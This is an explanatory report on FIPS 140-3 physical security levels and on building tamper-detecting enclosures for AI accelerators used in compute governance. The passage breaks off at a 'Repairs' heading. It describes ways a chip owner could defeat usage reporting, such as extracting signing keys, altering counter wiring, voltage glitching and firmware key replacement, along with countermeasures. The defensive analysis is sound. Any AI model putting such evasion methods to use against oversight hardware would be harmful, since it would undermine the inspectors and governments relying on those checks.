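# FIPS 140-3 physical security levels as a benchmark for tamper-resistant AI chip enclosures

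## The standard and the AI hardware it is used to judge

FIPS 140-3 is the United States government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt, decrypt and sign data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in 2019 as one of its Federal Information Processing Standards. The standard's four levels range from Level 1, which requires hardly any physical protection, to Level 4, which requires a housing that detects an intruder and destroys the keys before the intruder can reach them.

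Most products with a FIPS 140-3 rating are everyday ones such as bank equipment, self-encrypting disks, network switches and software libraries. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence now use the standard's upper levels as a benchmark for AI accelerators, the specialised data-centre chips, such as Nvidia GPUs, on which companies train and run AI models. Under these proposals, accelerators would report or restrict their own use, even against the owner's wishes. The owner keeps the chip in a private building and can spend as much time and use whatever tools they can pay for to tamper with it. FIPS 140-3 is the nearest existing standard for hardware that has to resist such an owner.

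### What a cryptographic module protects

For example, banks check PINs with a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed computer in the bank's data centre. When a customer types a PIN at a cash machine, the machine encrypts it and sends it to the bank's ordinary servers, which cannot read it and pass it to the HSM. The HSM decrypts the PIN internally, checks it, and sends back a yes or a no. Its keys never leave the box in readable form, so an administrator who controls every other server in the building can ask the HSM to check a PIN but cannot copy the key that protects all the PINs.

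What a FIPS 140-3 validation covers depends on where the module's boundary is drawn. The standard is based on an international one from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The newest edition of that text, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines a module as whatever carries out security functions inside a boundary, and the boundary as an "explicitly defined perimeter". For a hardware security module (HSM), that perimeter is usually the metal case or the circuit card, but it can be much smaller. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, a module may be a complete product or a component embedded in one. A large machine can therefore contain a validated module and still be mostly unprotected.

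The sensitive security parameters inside the module's boundary include public keys as well as private keys and passwords. An outsider can do harm by reading a private key or password, or by replacing a public key with a different one so that the module trusts the wrong party. ISO/IEC count both as a compromise.

Suppose a bribed technician gets an hour alone with the bank's HSM. If the HSM has only tamper evidence, the technician can open it and may take the keys, but will tear a seal or score a coating in the process. The bank can then discover the break-in if someone inspects the HSM. Tamper resistance adds an obstacle, such as a hard resin over the circuits that takes hours to remove and tends to pull the chips away with it, so the technician may run out of time or break the device. With tamper response, sensors detect the drill or the opened lid, and the HSM immediately erases its keys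 so that nobody can recover them, which is called zeroisation.

Good devices combine these protections. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device. Tamper response works with nobody present, but it can wipe the device by mistake.

### From FIPS 140-1 to FIPS 140-3

A working group from government and industry wrote the first version, FIPS 140-1, which appeared in 1994. According to the history in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which is FIPS 140-3, the group had in mind uses ranging from low-value administrative data in a guarded facility to data on which lives depend in a completely unprotected location. The standard's four levels let an agency choose only as much security as its situation required.

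On 17 July 1995 NIST and its Canadian counterpart, the Communications Security Establishment, set up the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) to check products against the standard. A vendor takes its module to an independent, accredited laboratory, which tests it and sends the results to the CMVP. The CMVP reviews the results and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, called a validation.

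FIPS 140-2 replaced the first version on 25 May 2001. NIST announced a successor in January 2005 and published a draft in July 2007 (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Development*, 2017), but consensus came only after ISO and IEC had revised their own standard in 2012. The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 on 22 March 2019. The Federal Register notice (2019) made it effective that September and scheduled testing to begin in September 2020.

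The content changed little despite the delay. According to NIST, the major changes are limited to new requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret without opening the device, for example by measuring the chip's power consumption. "FIPS 140-2 Level 4" in an older policy paper therefore means roughly the same physical protection as Level 4 of FIPS 140-3.

FIPS 140-3 is mandatory for US federal agencies, and for contractors who operate systems for them, when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Canadian federal agencies accept the same certificates. Private companies may adopt the standard voluntarily, but it imposes no duty on a firm that trains AI models on its own hardware. Any such duty would have to come from a new law, export licence or treaty that uses the standard's security levels.

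The attackers considered in FIPS 140-3 may differ from those an AI chip enclosure would face. NIST lists "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors" as examples, and says the main goal of a secure system is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The examples do not include a government trying to hide a large training run, which could gain far more than a bank thief. NIST also warns that conformance to the standard is not enough to make a particular module secure.

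### Where the requirements are written

FIPS 140-3 has only three pages after the front matter, and most of those are references. The technical requirements are in ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and the laboratory tests are in ISO/IEC 24759:2017. ISO and IEC based both standards on earlier FIPS 140 material, and the United States now uses them with revisions.

NIST keeps some control through its Special Publication (SP) 800-140 series. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, SP 800-140 adjusts the tests and the evidence that vendors must supply. Six companion volumes, lettered A to F, amend or replace the ISO annexes on documentation, security policies, approved algorithms, key establishment, authentication and the measurement of non-invasive attacks. None of them rewrites the ISO clause on physical security, so ISO's own text defines the physical security levels that AI proposals cite, with CMVP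 guidance on how to interpret it.

ISO sells that text, and each copy is for one person's use. To ease this restriction, NIST has given copies to researchers and small organisations, more than 150 of them according to the status page of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. A legislator who wants to write "Level 4" into a rule still cannot download the requirements for free, which is awkward for a public policy benchmark.

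The requirements fall into eleven areas:

- module specification: what the module consists of and where its boundary runs
- interfaces: the ports through which data and commands pass
- roles, services and authentication: who may do what, and how they prove who they are
- software and firmware security: checks that nobody has altered the code
- operational environment: the operating system under which the code runs
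- physical security: the housing, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature
- non-invasive security: resistance to attacks that open nothing
- management of sensitive security parameters: the creation, storage and erasure of keys
- self-tests: the module's checks on its own working
- life-cycle assurance: design, development, delivery and written guidance
- mitigation of other attacks: defences against threats outside the remaining areas

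Physical security is one of the areas FIPS 140-3 covers, and a module receives a level in each area as well as an overall level. A buyer therefore can't judge a module's enclosure from the label "FIPS 140-3 validated" alone. Physical security may not even apply. In NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the entry for the Go programming language's encryption library lists an overall Level 1 and "N/A" for physical security, because software has no housing to protect.

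The standard's eleven areas include no requirements on a module's supply chain or on the ownership and reputation of its supplier, as NIST points out, so the CMVP does not assess them. This gap matters for AI governance because two rival states that had to trust the same accelerator would care a good deal about who made it.

### The position in December 2026

The CMVP stopped taking new FIPS 140-2 submissions in April 2022, but existing certificates stayed active until September 2026. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives their end date as 21 September in its text and 22 September in its schedule. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 21 September, reported that the certificates moved to historical status that day. Historical status does not revoke a certificate, and agencies may still buy the modules for existing systems, but under NIST's rules they should not put them into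 new ones. A rule on AI hardware written now should refer to FIPS 140-3.

It is less clear which edition of the ISO text such a rule would incorporate. ISO and IEC published new editions of both the requirements and the tests in 2025, according to *Exciting News* (2025) from the testing laboratory atsec. NIST wrote into FIPS 140-3 that the latest edition of each applies, which read literally would have switched the whole programme over at once. In practice, the CMVP still appears to test against the older editions. On its transition status page, last updated on 13 April 2026, NIST tells vendors and laboratories to use the 2012 requirements and the 2017 tests. Carolyn French, the lead editor of the new requirements, told a 2025 conference that parts of them would need CMVP guidance first, according to atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025).

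The 2025 edition introduces attestation, a process by which someone outside the module can securely verify its identity and condition. The module produces a record, which can contain fingerprints of its firmware, its configuration settings and the state of its fuses. This matters for AI hardware because many AI governance proposals rely on such records.

### Why AI governance needs physical protection

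A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature built into AI hardware to verify or restrict how people use it. In a simple HEM, the manufacturer gives each accelerator a private signing key and a counter that tracks how much computation the chip has done. Once a day, the chip uses the key to sign a report containing its serial number, its firmware version and the day's count. The owner forwards the report to an inspectorate, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the owner edits the count, the signature will no longer match the report. The inspectorate can add up the counts from a data centre and check whether the total matches the training runs that the owner has declared.

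The signature is mathematically sound, but the owner has physical possession of the chip and can cheat in several ways if the chip is not physically protected.

The most damaging attack is to extract the signing key. An owner who opens the chip's package and reads the key out of its storage, or infers it from power measurements while the chip signs, no longer needs the chip to produce reports. An ordinary laptop can then sign a statement that the accelerator stood idle all month when it was training a model, or keep signing reports for an accelerator that the owner has sold abroad in breach of an export licence. The inspectorate still receives a valid signature every day, so it cannot detect the false reports by checking signatures.

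The owner can also leave the key alone and make the chip sign a false report with it. If the count travels along a reachable wire from the computing circuits to the signing circuit, the owner can cut the wire and feed in a smaller number. A brief, well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage may make the counter skip. The owner can also replace the public key that the chip uses to check firmware updates, then install firmware that undercounts.

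These attacks show why the boundary matters. A module that covers only the signing circuit could keep its key safe and still sign whatever number arrives from outside. The report is trustworthy only if the protected area also includes the counter and the path from it to the signing circuit. More ambitious rules require protecting most of the accelerator, which is much larger, hotter and more expensive to enclose than a bank's HSM.

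Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal for enforcing rules on how AI chips are used. The design places an accelerator and a separate checking processor inside a secure enclosure, a housing that shows, resists or responds to tampering. The processor examines what the accelerator does and can block work that breaks the rules. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties can change the rules later without replacing the hardware. The guarantees fail if the owner can open the enclosure unnoticed and bypass the processor.

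Erasing keys, the classic tamper response, leaves a bank's HSM in a safe state, but it doesn't stop an AI accelerator from training models unless the designers have made the chip unable to run without its keys. An accelerator without keys can no longer sign reports, however, so the inspectorate will notice that the reports have stopped.

Accelerators have begun to appear among the validated products. NIST's list of active validations held 771 certificates in late November 2026, including number 5446, issued on 28 July 2026 for Nvidia's H100 GPU, and number 5600, issued on 23 November for an Nvidia hardware module called Vera PSC. The list gives each module's vendor, name, type and date but not its security level, so neither entry establishes that the hardware would show evidence of, resist or respond to tampering by its owner. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 and had released its successors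 well before the certificate was issued. Nvidia may have applied late, but the CMVP has also had a long-standing backlog, which, according to atsec, it was still working to clear in 2025. A rule that required validation before sale would have to account for that backlog.

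## What each physical level requires and what a certificate shows

Each of the four physical security levels adds requirements to those of the level below. At Level 1, almost nothing would stop a technician with an hour alone with a bank's hardware security module (HSM) from reaching its keys, while at Level 4 the technician should not be able to reach them at all.

### From Level 1 to Level 4

Level 1 requires production-grade components with standard passivation, according to *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), AMD's customer guide to the standard. Passivation is the thin sealing layer that protects any commercial chip from moisture and dirt. An ordinary circuit board meets this requirement, and a technician can open the case with a screwdriver and leave no trace.

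Level 2 adds tamper evidence and opacity. The housing or coating must show marks if someone tries to get in and must hide the internal workings from view. Doors and covers need pick-resistant locks or tamper-evident seals. Level 2 doesn't require the module to react to a break-in, so a technician who opens it may still be able to take the cryptographic keys.

Level 3 requires a strong or hard enclosure. If the module has removable covers or doors, it must detect when one is opened and immediately zeroise all unprotected secrets. Ventilation holes need a bend, baffle or other barrier to keep probes away from the circuits. Any seals must carry unique numbers, so an attacker cannot replace a broken seal with an identical one.

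A Level 3 module must also remain secure at abnormal temperatures and voltages, which the vendor can show in two ways. With environmental failure protection (EFP), circuits in the module monitor temperature and voltage, and shut the module down or erase its secrets when either leaves the normal range. With environmental failure testing (EFT), the module needs no such circuits, but a laboratory must test it outside that range and confirm that it stays secure.

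A technician who drills through the side wall of a Level 3 module instead of opening the lid may meet only hard metal or resin, without triggering a response. Level 4 requires tamper detection and response across the entire enclosure. It also makes EFP compulsory and is the only level that requires protection against fault induction, in which someone deliberately disturbs a chip to cause an error they can exploit. For example, an owner might disturb an accelerator's supply voltage to make its usage counter skip.

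| Level | Housing | Response to intrusion | Abnormal voltage and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts, standard passivation | None required | None required |
| 2 | Tamper-evident, hides the interior | None required | None required |
| 3 | Strong or hard, protected vents, numbered seals | Zeroisation when a cover or door opens | EFP or EFT |
| 4 | As Level 3 | Detection and zeroisation across the whole enclosure | EFP, plus protection against fault induction |

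Some of these requirements are new in FIPS 140-3. FIPS 140-2 required EFP or EFT only at Level 4 and let the vendor choose between them. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) lists that choice as a Level 3 requirement, and EFP and fault protection as Level 4 requirements. A FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate therefore doesn't show that a module can withstand extreme heat or cold. FIPS 140-3 also dropped the Level 4 requirement for a formal mathematical model of the module's design.

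atsec also counted the laboratory tests for physical security. FIPS 140-3 has 14 at Level 1, 27 at Level 2, 68 at Level 3 and 77 at Level 4, against 16, 25, 56 and 71 under FIPS 140-2. The biggest jump is between Levels 2 and 3, but the number of tests is a poor guide to difficulty. Making a whole enclosure sensitive to drilling is much harder than adding a switch to its lid.

### How laboratories test a module

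NIST has amended some of the ISO tests. For a hard enclosure or coating, *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) requires the vendor to explain why the material's strength suits the design. The tester then checks its hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor specifies for operation, storage and distribution. Otherwise, an attacker might get through a tough resin by warming it until it softens or freezing it until it cracks.

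Environmental failure protection (EFP) circuits must measure temperature and voltage continuously. For environmental failure testing (EFT), the tester heats and cools the module from its normal range towards the point where it shuts down or erases its secrets. A module that keeps working normally also passes.

To test zeroisation, the tester records which secrets the module holds, gives the erase command and then tries to use each secret in a cryptographic operation. The tester also checks that erasure is fast enough that an attacker cannot exploit the delay. A module can count as zeroised even if some secrets remain, provided they are encrypted or stored inside another validated module.

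Schaffer requires the laboratory to describe its method, tools and results, and puts the burden of proof on the vendor when the vendor's reasoning about zeroisation is unclear. Much still depends on the laboratory's skill, particularly at Level 4, where it has to think of ways to get into the enclosure.

### What a GPU, a server tray and a rack would be

The physical requirements also depend on the module's form, which the standard calls its embodiment. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, such as the chip in a smart card. A multi-chip embedded module, such as a plug-in card, has several chips and sits inside a larger product that may have no protection of its own. A multi-chip stand-alone module, such as an encrypting router, has several chips in its own protected case.

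The differences between single-chip and multi-chip modules matter most at Level 4. Multi-chip modules need an envelope that detects cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving and triggers zeroisation. A single chip can instead have a hard, opaque coating that is likely to destroy the chip if someone peels or dissolves it. A rule that required only Level 4 could therefore admit a chip that resists intrusion but does not detect it.

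A GPU could fall under more than one embodiment. If the boundary encloses only a security block on the processor, the module counts as a single chip, no matter how much of the GPU is left unprotected. NIST's list of active validations includes several such "sub-chip" modules from Micron, Kioxia, Samsung and Winbond. If the boundary encloses the processor, its separate memory chips and the board that carries them, the GPU would be a multi-chip embedded module.

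A server tray would most likely be a stand-alone module if its own case formed the boundary. The nearest precedent is the ENFORCER R1, a secure computer blade from the American company Private Machines. According to CyberSecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER*, several blades fit into one server, and each runs programs and works as an HSM. NIST's *Certificate #3932* classifies the R1 as multi-chip stand-alone and describes a Level 4 enclosure that zeroises its secrets on tampering. The enclosure protects only the blade, not the whole server.

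A rack could in principle be a stand-alone module too, but its doors, vents, cable openings and coolant pipes would all become part of the surface to protect. Opening the door to replace a failed tray would also erase the secrets of every other tray that relied on the rack for protection. Smaller enclosures would make maintenance and false alarms less disruptive.

### Attacks that leave the enclosure intact

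FIPS 140-3 rates non-invasive security separately from physical security. An attacker can infer a key from a chip's power consumption without touching the enclosure, so a tamper sensor would not detect the attack. At every level, vendors must document the defences they have built against such attacks, and atsec notes that Levels 3 and 4 involve additional testing.

Those tests need a metric, such as how much a chip's power consumption may reveal after a given number of measurements. NIST reserves a volume of its guidance, SP 800-140F, for the metrics it approves, but does not appear to have approved any. The 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC requirements adds an existing test standard, ISO/IEC 17825, to the relevant annex, but the CMVP still tests against the 2012 edition.

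A module can earn a high overall rating with no result for non-invasive security. The QASM, an HSM from the Canadian company Crypto4A, received its FIPS 140-3 certificate in August 2026. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* lists it at Level 3 overall and Level 3 for physical security, with "N/A" for non-invasive security. The QASM may well have good defences against power measurement, but its rating is not evidence of them. An inspectorate that relied on an accelerator's signing key would need separate tests of these defences in the accelerator.

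### Reading a certificate

A CMVP certificate has a public web page that summarizes it. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the IBM 4770-001, a cryptographic coprocessor on a plug-in card. The page gives the standard as FIPS 140-2, the overall level as 4 and the embodiment as multi-chip embedded. It also lists the exact hardware part numbers and firmware versions, the testing laboratory (atsec) and the certificate's expiry date (21 September 2026).

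A module's overall level is the lowest rating it earned in any applicable area, as Smith, Perez and colleagues explained in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1999). Areas with a different rating appear under "Security Level Exceptions". For the 4770-001, the only exception is mitigation of other attacks, marked "N/A", so its physical security is Level 4, the same as its overall level.

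Readers who skip a certificate's exceptions can badly misjudge an enclosure. Two versions of an older IBM card, the 4758, both held an overall Level 3 under FIPS 140-1. One ran IBM's CP/Q++ operating system and had Level 4 physical security, according to certificate data republished by the software company Cryptsoft. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* lists the other with Level 3 physical security plus environmental protection or testing, and with Level 4 for its interfaces and several other areas. The first version had the stronger enclosure, despite the same overall rating.

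A few vendors put the ratings in the product's name, though most don't. Apple's entries on NIST's list include key stores marked "SL2/PHY3", which means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

A certificate covers only the module versions and conditions it lists. The ENFORCER R1's certificate, for example, applies only when the operator uses a trusted path described in the security policy. The consolidated certificate that NIST (2025) issued for November 2025 adds that a product may carry the FIPS label only while it uses the validated version of the module. It also states that nobody has tested the module's reliability and that neither government gives a warranty. Reliability matters a great deal in an AI data centre, because a site with 100,000 accelerators would face constant disruption if each enclosure wrongly erased its keys once a year.

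### A Level 4 module in detail

The certificate page links to the vendor's security policy, a public document that describes the module's boundary, rules and protections. IBM's *4768 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2021) is a useful example because it gives actual tamper thresholds. The 4768 has a FIPS 140-2 validation, but its physical protections resemble those that FIPS 140-3 requires at Level 4.

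The 4768 has two circuit boards. The upper board is suspended above the lower one inside a secure envelope, which is the module's boundary. The lower board plugs into the host computer and is outside that boundary. The module is rated Level 4 in every area except operational environment and mitigation of other attacks, which do not apply.

The card distinguishes between hard and soft tampering. Any of these events counts as hard tampering:

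- a break or short circuit in the mesh that surrounds the electronics
- more than about 4.2 volts on the 3.3-volt supply or the battery line, or about 6.3 volts on the 5-volt supply
- a battery below about 2.4 volts
- a temperature below about −38°C or above about 90°C, even in storage or transit
- an attempt to change the configuration of the tamper controller

The card then takes less than a millisecond to clear the memory that holds its secrets. It can't start again without them, so it is permanently disabled. This happens if the battery runs flat as well as if someone drills into the card.

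Soft tampering covers milder conditions, such as an operating temperature below 0°C or above 83°C. The card stays in reset until conditions return to normal and keeps its secrets, so an air conditioning failure does not permanently disable it.

The Level 4 validation covers only the lowest layers of firmware, which start the card, check new software and answer queries about the card's condition. It does not cover the operating system or the applications, and IBM warns that if the owner runs them, the card is no longer operating as a validated module. The card's main processor does not run in the validated mode. A bank that buys a 4768 to process payments therefore gets a Level 4 enclosure around software that the laboratory did not assess.

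Vendors can include more software in the validation. The certificate for the newer 4770-001 lists firmware versions for all three of the card's software segments, including the application through which customers use it. A rule on AI accelerators would need to specify which software the certificate must cover, because validating the enclosure and startup code would not show that the software counting the chip's computations was sound.

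By contrast, the QASM's boundary is an aluminium housing, and Crypto4A fits the module into larger appliances alongside ordinary Linux computers, up to four of them in one model. Those computers send requests to the QASM but sit outside the boundary. An AI server with a small validated security module beside its GPUs would have the same layout, so the validation would not cover the GPUs.

### The IBM 4758 and the first Level 4 certificate

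In the late 1990s the IBM 4758 became the first device to earn Level 4 under any version of the standard. It was a plug-in card with a general-purpose processor, and IBM wanted other companies to write their own secure applications for it. Smith and colleagues, who worked on the card at IBM, describe its design and testing. This is the vendor's own account, and one of them had helped draft FIPS 140-1, but they are frank about how much the standard left open.

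The hardest problem was deciding how small a hole the card had to detect. Read literally, Level 4 allowed no undetected penetration, which no laboratory could test. IBM, the laboratory and NIST negotiated a specification based on the best drilling and probing methods of the time, and the laboratory then tried as many attacks as it could. A Level 4 rating is therefore tied to the tools the parties had in mind at the time of testing, and such tools improve over time.

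Erasing the keys was also difficult. IBM stored them in memory that loses its contents without power, so the card could erase them by cutting the power and shorting the supply line to ground. But under some conditions, such memory can retain an imprint of old data, so the card needed environmental protection circuits to prevent those conditions at all times, even when it was unplugged.

FIPS 140-1 also required a formal proof that the card's control software was secure. The team built a mathematical model of the software and checked it with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. This work exceeded two doctoral theses in length and complexity, and the full documentation approached 1,000 pages. Smith and colleagues found that manufacturing the enclosure on a production line was at least as complex as designing it. AI chip makers would probably face the same problem,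 since they would need far larger enclosures and far more of them.

Researchers later published an attack that extracted keys from a 4758 through the commands of its banking software, without breaking into the enclosure. The physical rating was still correct, because it covered attempts to get in through the walls. Every useful module also accepts data and commands through its ports, and an accelerator in a Level 4 enclosure would accept a large volume of both.

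### How many Level 4 devices exist

Level 4 devices have always been rare. An April 2025 report on flexHEG counted four, all from IBM and Private Machines. IBM's 4767, 4768, 4769 and 4770 cards and the ENFORCER R1 all received their certificates under FIPS 140-2. The 4767's certificate lapsed and moved to the historical list first, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164*, and the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved there in September 2026.

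The number of Level 4 modules under FIPS 140-3 is uncertain, both overall and for physical security alone. NIST's list of active validations does not show levels, and no module name on it includes "Level 4". The list does not name any IBM coprocessor, although two hardware entries show neither a vendor nor a product.

The ENFORCER R2, the successor to the R1, is the module on the list most likely to be Level 4. The R2 received certificate number 5569 on 9 November 2026. It had been waiting for review under FIPS 140-3 since at least September 2025, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates. Neither the certificate record nor the MIP entry gives the R2's level.

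Another candidate is the CSe-Series from the HSM maker Utimaco, which *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a Utimaco publication, describes as "in progress" for Level 4. Utimaco received a certificate for its u.trust Anchor module on 1 April 2026, but the list does not show whether the certificate covers the CSe-Series. A government that required Level 4 enclosures for AI accelerators today would rely on very few experienced suppliers, whose validated devices are HSMs and small secure computers, not AI accelerators.

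## Building a tamper-detecting enclosure around an AI accelerator

The devices known to have reached Level 4 are cards and small computers that produce little heat by data-centre standards. An enclosure around an AI accelerator can use the same kinds of sensor, but its wall must also let out more than a kilowatt of heat and carry hundreds of gigabytes of data a second. The hardware inside also fails often enough that designers must plan for repairs.

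### From a cut wire to erased keys

Most tamper-detecting enclosures have a conductive mesh in their walls, a thin conductor folded back and forth so closely that a drill cannot pass between the strands. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold charge). Cutting a strand raises the resistance, and pressing two strands together lowers it. If the reading moves too far from normal, the circuit erases the keys.

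Active sensing of this kind can respond in about a millisecond, according to *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's report on flexHEG (2025). In that time, a drill advancing at a millimetre a second would move a thousandth of a millimetre. On an accelerator, the erased keys could include the one the GPU needs to start up, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises.

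An attacker may try to bypass the mesh. Chilling a memory chip can make it keep its contents after the power goes off, so the enclosure needs a temperature sensor. Light sensors can detect an opened lid or a laser, voltage sensors can detect attempts to make a chip skip an instruction, and radiation sensors can detect X-rays. Petrie and Aarne also suggest measuring how fast the temperature changes, and spreading the sensors out so that each can trigger the response even if an attacker disables another.

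Temperature limits are harder to set for an accelerator than for the cryptographic cards banks use. One such card, the IBM 4768, erases its secrets above about 90°C. A GPU's heat output can rise by hundreds of watts within moments of starting a training run, so a limit on the rate of temperature change that suits the card could cause a false tamper alarm on the GPU.

The sensors also need a battery. Without one, an owner could unplug the accelerator, drill through the unpowered mesh and take the keys. The battery has to last from when the device leaves a trusted factory, through shipping and storage, until someone scraps it. Battery life limits the useful life of a bank's HSM, but it may matter less for accelerators, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes last about three years.

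### Making the key out of the wall

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is an object whose tiny manufacturing differences act as a fingerprint, from which a circuit can derive a secret key. If the enclosure itself is the PUF, damaging its wall destroys the key, so the device doesn't need a battery while it is off.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope of this type, 18.5 by 9 centimetres, that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of copper electrodes that are 0.1 millimetres wide. The capacitance where the electrodes cross differs slightly from one envelope to the next. When the device starts, a circuit takes 128 measurements of these differences, corrects them for noise and derives a key that decrypts the board's other secrets. Drilling a hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes.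 The circuit should then derive the wrong key, leaving the secrets encrypted.

The correction step is difficult to get right because a circuit that corrects too little could lock out the legitimate user in a warm room, while one that corrects too much could correct the damage done by a drill and reveal the key to an attacker. Garb and colleagues analysed data from a related flat cover and found that heating it from 20°C to 60°C shifted some measurements by as much as 1,500 units, while ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 129. They designed an error-correcting code for this problem. In simulation it gave 100 bits of security, meaning that an attacker who had drilled the enclosure would still need about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses to find the key.

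A stronger key needs more measurements. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated that 128 bits of security would need at least 459 measurements in a practical scenario, and showed that 1,400 would be enough under the attacks they modelled. An accelerator enclosure would have room for 1,400, but reading them one at a time would take about half a second at the 0.39 milliseconds per measurement that Garb and colleagues report.

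Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. A PUF enclosure therefore still needs faster sensors while it is switched on. They also point out two weaknesses that matter for AI governance:

- The key must protect something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. If one employee of the manufacturer leaked a readable copy, an owner could use it to restart every accelerator whose enclosure had been drilled.
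- The circuit has to read the key in order to use it, and an attacker might capture it at that moment with microscopic probes or a laser.

One defence against probing is a "strong" PUF, which can produce many different keys so that the circuit does not keep reading the same one. However, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) notes in a review of PUFs built into chips that strong PUFs have not yet been shown to be secure, and that attackers have used machine learning against them.

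Many ordinary chips contain a physical unclonable function (PUF) made from memory cells. It gives the chip a key but does not protect the rest of the hardware, so a PUF listed on a data sheet is not evidence of a tamper-detecting enclosure.

### Radio sensing

Radio can monitor a whole case without a mesh in every wall. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) introduced a design in which a transmitter and a receiver inside the case record how radio waves travel between them. Inserting a probe changes this signal, and the system triggers an alarm if the signal differs enough from a reference recorded in a trusted place. The method suits existing servers, and a trusted technician can record a new reference after a repair. Like a mesh, it needs constant power.

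Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) tested radio sensing in a desktop computer case of 43 by 43 by 20.5 centimetres in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick two centimetres into the case through each of 250 holes in the lid. Using 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, the system detected the needle at every hole. Using that much spectrum could interfere with licensed users, so the researchers also tried a 20-megahertz band, where the system missed 77.2% of the insertions. They then added a panel of 64 electronically controlled reflectors. Tuning the reflections improved detection in the narrow band, and changing them unpredictably made it harder for an attacker to fake a normal signal.

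The results are promising for a server-sized enclosure, but the test was easier than a real deployment. It used a laboratory analyser outside the case and a metal probe, which probably disturbs the radio waves more than a plastic or glass tool would. The wide-band sweep covered 7,000 frequencies and, at the analyser's settings, would have taken most of a second, far longer than a mesh needs to detect tampering.

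### Heat

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. The wall can either pass between the chip and its cooler or surround them both.

A wall between the chip and the cooler has to be extremely thin and conduct heat well. The envelope that Garb and colleagues describe is only 0.3 millimetres thick, but it is mostly polyimide, a plastic that insulates against heat. By a rough calculation, moving 1,200 watts through it over a chip of about 16 square centimetres would take a temperature difference of around 1,000°C, so a wall there would need a different material.

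If the wall also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to carry the heat out. Air that warms by 15°C must flow at about 65 litres a second to remove 1,200 watts, which requires large openings. The barriers that Level 3 requires at vents partly protect such openings, and Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes baffles of this kind in an HSM. Petrie and Aarne propose blowing the air through metal-coated foam that has no straight path to the inside, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape.

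Water can do the same job at only about 1.2 litres a minute, so narrow pipes are enough. The pipes can run through the enclosure wall, though an attacker might try to pass a probe along them. Alternatively, a closed loop inside the enclosure can pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall, so no pipe leads from the outside to the chip. Petrie and Aarne list both options.

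The heat exchanger makes the chip run somewhat warmer, because heat only flows from a hotter liquid to a cooler one. Data centres have little temperature margin to spare. According to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), many now save energy by supplying water at 18°C to 25°C instead of chilled water, and the warmer water can already cause temperature spikes that slow the chips down. Even so, liquid cooling looks much easier to secure than air cooling, and dense racks such as Nvidia's NVL72 use it anyway.

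### Data links

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so companies split the training work across thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results. An H100 can send and receive 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Unless the enclosure contains the entire cluster, those links have to pass through its wall.

An owner could tap an unprotected cable to copy a model, or alter the data passing through the cable to mislead the checking processor. The accelerators therefore need to encrypt all data leaving the enclosure and authenticate all data entering it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting AI models from theft, likewise calls for data to arrive encrypted and for only the accelerator to decrypt it.

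Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing capacity it would take to encrypt the traffic crossing the enclosure wall. They assumed that encrypting and authenticating each byte with AES-GCM, a widely used method, takes about 75 operations. At 900 billion bytes a second, that is 67.5 trillion operations a second, or about 3% of the H100's capacity of 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated encryption circuits might be more efficient. Encrypting the traffic to the H100's high-bandwidth memory as well would take about another 11%, which is a good reason to put that memory inside the wall.

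Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the NVLink connections among its 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat. This protects data on the cables but does not detect someone drilling into a GPU.

Power cables cross the enclosure wall too, so an owner can still measure power consumption. Maringer and Hiller consider it infeasible to extract a key this way when the attacker can access only the whole board's power supply, because many components share it. An accelerator's owner might have a better chance if the GPU is left idle while the much smaller signing circuit runs.

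### Repairs

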